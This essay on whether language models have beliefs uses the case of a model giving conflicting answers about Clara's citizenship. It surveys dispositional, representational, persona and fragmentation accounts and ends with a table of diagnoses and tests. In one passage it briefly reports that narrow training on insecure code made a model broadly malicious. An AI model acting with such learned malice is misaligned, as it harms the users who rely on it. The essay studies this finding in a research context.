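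If we deny that the model has the belief, we have to treat "Japan" as a memorised reply. This is plausible if the model gives that answer only to questions it saw in training, but much less so if it also answers new wordings of the question correctly, corrects people who call Clara Brazilian, and uses her new citizenship when it reasons step by step.

We can explain both answers by saying that the model believes both claims. But that description would be equally true of a model with the opposite pattern, which answered "Brazil" when asked for Clara's citizenship and named the emperor when asked for her head of state. Anyone relying on one of these models would want to know which pattern it had. Elga and Rayo raised the same problem with their example of two witnesses.

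Only the description that mentions tasks distinguishes the two models, so it is the best for predicting what they will do. It is also the most cumbersome, and Norby's objection to lists of conditions applies to it unless it predicts a model's answers to new questions.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

For most purposes we want a shorter answer. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* offers one by applying his dispositional view to models. On this view, the mechanism behind the dispositions doesn't matter, so even an alien with a completely different kind of mind would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it recoiled from them, refused to buy them and thought less of anyone who wore them.

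Because feelings are part of the pattern, a model without consciousness would be at best an in-between believer. Schwitzgebel therefore defines "belief*", with an asterisk, which leaves conscious experience out. A model has the belief* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently gives P as its answer when someone asks about P directly.
- It frequently relies on P when P is relevant to another answer, for instance because P supports a conclusion that someone has asked about.
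- It rarely denies P, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it.
- It commonly draws the plain consequences of P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is about to write.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it gets evidence against P.

Clara's model meets the condition about direct questions. But it doesn't use her new citizenship to work out who her head of state is. It names the president of Brazil, which contradicts what plainly follows from that citizenship. It has the belief* only partly, at best.

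Shi's results suggest that training can move a model along this scale. It would be an exaggeration to say that the models "commonly" drew the consequences of the new facts after ordinary fine-tuning. But they seem to have done so after the modified fine-tuning, when they answered most of the questions correctly. If so, the modified training brought them closer to believing* facts that they could already state.

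Schwitzgebel doesn't specify how much of the pattern is enough. He recommends ascribing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose. Saying that the model believes Clara is Japanese is good enough if you only want to fill in the citizenship box on a form, but it could mislead someone who plans to ask the model which embassy could help her.

Schwitzgebel tested models in early 2025 and found that they often did poorly even on simple questions. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. He thought models of the time did much better with common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

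### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are sceptical that we can find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. You can learn how confident people are by offering them bets, but it isn't clear that a model wants to win. On the other hand, we can inspect everything that happens inside a model. So they look for an internal representation of truth, a way in which the model marks claims as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write. They set four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

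- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly correct on subjects the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** the marks are logically consistent and don't change when someone rephrases a claim.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the marks works for every subject.
- **Use:** the marks help to determine what the model writes.

Each of a model's internal states can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the most uniform case, the states for true claims would always lie further along one direction than the states for false ones. A probe that learned this direction from claims about cities would also work for claims about plants. It would even work for subjects where we don't know the truth, which is where we would most like to know what a model believes.

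The evidence on uniformity was discouraging when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote. In earlier work, they had tested probes that seemed to detect truth with more than 80 percent accuracy on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Other researchers found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of belief. They regard uniformity as a practical requirement, because a representation would be of little use if we had to find it again for each new sentence. They expect better methods to reveal more uniformity.

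Fragmentation is independent of a failure of uniformity, though the two may look alike. A model could mark truth one way for cities and another way for numbers, and still act on a single coherent picture of the world. Clara's model could instead mark truth the same way everywhere, but mark "Clara is a citizen of Japan" as true when asked about her citizenship and as false when asked about her head of state.

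Fragmentation conflicts instead with coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way, and we can't understand Clara's model like that. A defender of fragmentation could require coherence only within each elicitation condition. Clara's model could then have beliefs, but if we could make the conditions as narrow as we liked, almost any model would meet the requirement.

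In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that belief requires both representations and robust dispositions to act. They think models clearly have representations. For example, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then use probes to determine from its internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

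The evidence about action is less clear. Models that write software can break a goal into parts, follow a plan and revise it when a test fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and desires. But a model's behaviour can also change a lot when someone slightly rewords a prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs at all. On the fragmentation account, instability is compatible with belief if the changes follow a pattern, because we can then credit the model with several belief states. Otherwise, we have no reason to credit it with any.

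### Is a divided model irrational?

We would expect a person who gave these two answers about Clara to notice the conflict and resolve it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether we can demand the same of a model. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break a norm that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

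The demand for coherence applies to beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues hold that a belief is defective if it is false. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, you make no mistake by imagining that you are, but you do by believing it.

They argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no states of this kind. Its internal states are supposed to help it match the training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose some of the text about Clara dates from before she changed citizenship and some from after. A model that continued the old documents with "Brazil" and the new ones with "Japan" would be doing what its training rewarded. Even if the model had an internal picture of the world, that picture could be false without being defective, as long as it predicted the text well.

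Developers usually train chatbots further, using people's ratings of their answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the ratings reward truthfulness, truth can become part of the function of the model's internal states, and those states can become beliefs. So whether Clara's model is irrational depends on how it was trained. Fine-tuning on sentences about Clara only rewards the model for predicting those sentences. Its conflicting answers break a norm if it has also been trained for truthfulness, but not otherwise.

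This argument may apply to people too. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and people came to track the truth as a by-product. If human beliefs can be judged by whether they're true despite that history, it isn't obvious why a model's internal states couldn't be, even after training on prediction alone. The distinction between arational and irrational models wouldn't change the access table anyway, because both kinds could give the same answers to every question about Clara.

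### A different believer for every text

The main alternative to fragmentation is the idea that a model imitates many authors, each with their own beliefs. Models train on text written by people who disagree with one another, and working out what kind of person is writing a document helps a model predict how it continues. When a model gives conflicting answers, it may be imitating two people who disagree, in which case no single thinker has conflicting beliefs.

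Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of propositions, type B authors believed a different set, and type O authors believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions by one author, and trained a small language model on them. The three types were equally common, and the articles weren't labelled by author type.

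The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the model learned to write articles that mostly didn't. Of its articles, 31 percent were consistent with a type A author, 33 percent with a type B author, and 36 percent only with a type O author. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the model's internal state halfway through an article with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for type A articles, it wrote like a type A author 89 percent of the time and like a type O author otherwise.

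Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on such a mixture to believe anything as a whole, and that the beliefs belong only to the authors it models in a particular context. In one of his examples, he gave GPT-3 a prompt about someone called Pat watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt said Pat was a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. The answers differ because the prompts describe Pat differently, so we wouldn't conclude that GPT-3 had two beliefs about falling leaves.

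Both accounts can be true of the same text. People with fragmented beliefs presumably wrote some of what models train on, and a model that imitated one of them well would have to reproduce the divisions in that person's beliefs. The encyclopedia doesn't test this, because an author of type O asserts contradictory propositions at random, not according to the situation.

Imitation is a weaker explanation for the answers of Clara's model than it first appears. Someone who wrote before Clara changed citizenship would name the president of Brazil as her head of state, but would also say she was a Brazilian citizen. We would need to explain why the model imitates an up-to-date author when asked about her citizenship and an outdated one when asked about her head of state, since neither question contains any clue about the author.

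Imitation is a better explanation when a conversation sets up a role. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes giving a Gemma model a prewritten conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the AI ends up describing itself as a god. The model's internal representations of truth stayed roughly the same for general questions, but they reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that correct answers were represented as false and incorrect ones as true.

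A character with unusual views about chakras and ordinary views about everything else would produce this pattern. So would two fragments that overlap on ordinary facts, just as Lewis's fragments both included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. Or the model's beliefs may have stayed the same and only its way of marking truth flipped for this subject, which Herrmann and Levinstein would count as a failure of uniformity. To decide, we would need to know whether the model relied on the reversed answers in other tasks.

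### Weights, conversations and characters

So far, "the model" could refer to several things. The same set of weights can run in millions of conversations at once and produce different characters in them. If the conflicting answers about Clara came from different believers, we wouldn't need fragmented beliefs to explain them.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. One is that each conversation may create a new agent, so the agent playing chess with you today has no interest in the poetry that another agent wrote for you yesterday. The other is that a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

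Neither reply works for Clara's model. At the start of a new conversation, before anyone has asked anything, the model is already disposed to answer "Japan" to one question and to name the president of Brazil in answer to the other. Like the witness sitting at home, it has both dispositions at once, so treating each conversation as a separate agent doesn't remove the conflict. It is also hard to see whom the model would please by naming the wrong head of state.

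*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the candidates more systematically. One is the model in general, defined by its design and weights. The philosopher David Chalmers objects that this is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too variably to reflect one set of beliefs. The hardware is no better, because servers in New York, Texas and California might handle successive parts of one conversation, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once.

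This leaves the conversation itself, meaning the model as it runs on one exchange, whatever hardware it uses. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that almost nothing connects one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that later steps also draw on the internal states from earlier ones. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model represented the word "rabbit" before it wrote any of the new line, and this representation guided the words leading up to "rabbit". The plan was not in the transcript at that point.

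Beckmann and Butlin think characters are also serious candidates if they are stable enough to reappear in different conversations, and they call such characters personas. In a preliminary experiment, they used a conversation that had gradually led Qwen3 32B to talk as if it were conscious. They shifted only the stored internal states from the model's own replies towards those of its usual assistant persona, leaving the transcript unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. With the original states, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and with the shifted states, it always called itself a "language model".

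But a model doesn't always change its beliefs when it plays a character. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which models convincingly played historical figures, while how they internally represented statements as true or false stayed largely the same. These representations changed more widely when narrow training, such as on insecure code, had made a model broadly malicious. So a model that writes as Charles Darwin may still represent the facts much as it did before.

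We may not need to choose one believer for every purpose. It seems sensible to attribute beliefs that hold across conversations to the model, and beliefs added by a conversation's text to that conversation. Clara's new citizenship is stored in the weights, so it carries over to every new conversation, but if a user mentions that she has since become French, that affects only that conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a similar distinction between lasting representations in a model's weights and temporary ones in its internal states.

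Experiments by Smolin and Wilder suggest that these two levels are often close. When a model reasoned about the same case on separate occasions, its conclusion on one occasion helped predict its decisions on another. So beliefs tend to be similar across conversations that share weights, but they can diverge as soon as the reasoning does.

### Four diagnoses and how to test them

A model may fail to combine two facts for four main reasons, each of which requires a different test. It may lack one of the facts. It may have both but not retrieve one of them when asked. It may retrieve both but fail to work out what follows from them. Or it may be answering as a character who doesn't share its usual beliefs.

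| Diagnosis | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Information absent | Ask for each fact separately, in several wordings and as multiple choice | The model fails every version for one of the facts |
| Information not accessed | Add a reminder that doesn't state either fact | The model now answers correctly |
| Information accessed but not processed | Put both facts in the prompt and ask for an immediate answer | The model can repeat both facts but still can't combine them |
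| Different characters | Specify the same well-informed speaker in every prompt | The conflict between the answers disappears |

Multiple choice matters because a model, like Lucille, may recognise a fact that it can't recall. A reminder such as "Clara has changed citizenship" doesn't mention Japan, but it might suggest that the writer is well informed. So we should first specify who is writing and then see whether the reminder still helps. If it does, the model had trouble accessing the fact.

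Putting both facts in the prompt can reveal a problem with processing but can't rule one out, since models combine facts from a prompt more easily than facts from their weights. To check for a processing problem, we have to examine the model's internal states. According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it carries the information and the model uses that information. Researchers can test the first condition with a probe and the second by changing the state. If probes find both facts while the model answers, but changing the states that carry them doesn't affect the answer, the model has retrieved the facts and failed to process them.

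Clara's model answered the direct questions correctly, which rules out missing information. It also succeeded when both facts were in the prompt, so a general processing problem is unlikely. Shi's experiments suggest that the model had trouble accessing what it knew, because replacing the internal state for a phrase like "Clara's country" corrected many of the answers. They also count against the explanation that the model was playing different characters, since the replacement didn't change the prompt and so gave the model no new clue about who was speaking. But many answers stayed wrong after the replacement, so access probably wasn't the only problem.

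### Do the rows predict new answers?

The table for Clara's model predicts that any question describing her country without naming it will get a Brazilian answer. If some of the answers were Brazilian and others Japanese, with no pattern, that row of the table would be useless.

In most of Shi's cases, the internal state for the description was still closer to the old entity than to the new one after fine-tuning. The same state would feed into any question about the country, so there is some reason to expect that a model that gives old information in one answer will also give it in others. But many of the wrong answers in Shi's experiments repeated the new country's name, which we wouldn't expect from the row for Clara's model. Nobody seems to have tested whether the remaining errors occur together.

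Smolin and Wilder ran a version of this test on models that had all the evidence in the prompt. They worked out how a model's degree of belief related to its decisions under two of their three wordings, and used this to predict its decisions under the third. They did the same with their three subjects, for example using the medical and scientific cases to predict decisions about Werewolf. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models even when both the wording and the subject were new, but were much less accurate for weaker models.

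This suggests that we can often describe what the most capable models believe without mentioning conditions. If a single degree of belief predicts how a model will answer, decide and bet, its table needs only one row for all these tasks, and we can say, for example, that the model thinks a patient probably has kidney disease.

Other tasks need separate rows. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence could be true but is absurd to assert, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The models mostly recognised the absurdity, and they accepted the sentence far more often when the speaker was only reading its first half aloud from a worksheet.

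The researchers then compared how models speak with how they interpret other speakers. They described someone whose evidence shows that a claim is true but who believes it is false. When the models chose what to say in that position, they would only deny the claim. But when they had to work out who might have said the paradoxical sentence, they included a person in that position. Letting the models reason first made such mismatches between speaking and interpreting more common.

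Zheng and colleagues think the models had learned a rule about these sentences and applied it without drawing on what they would say themselves. Moore's name appeared in most of the written reasoning from some models. Whatever the cause, predicting how these models speak from how they interpret others would often give the wrong answer. As with Ron, who plays chess well but gives bad advice about it, we need a separate row for each task.
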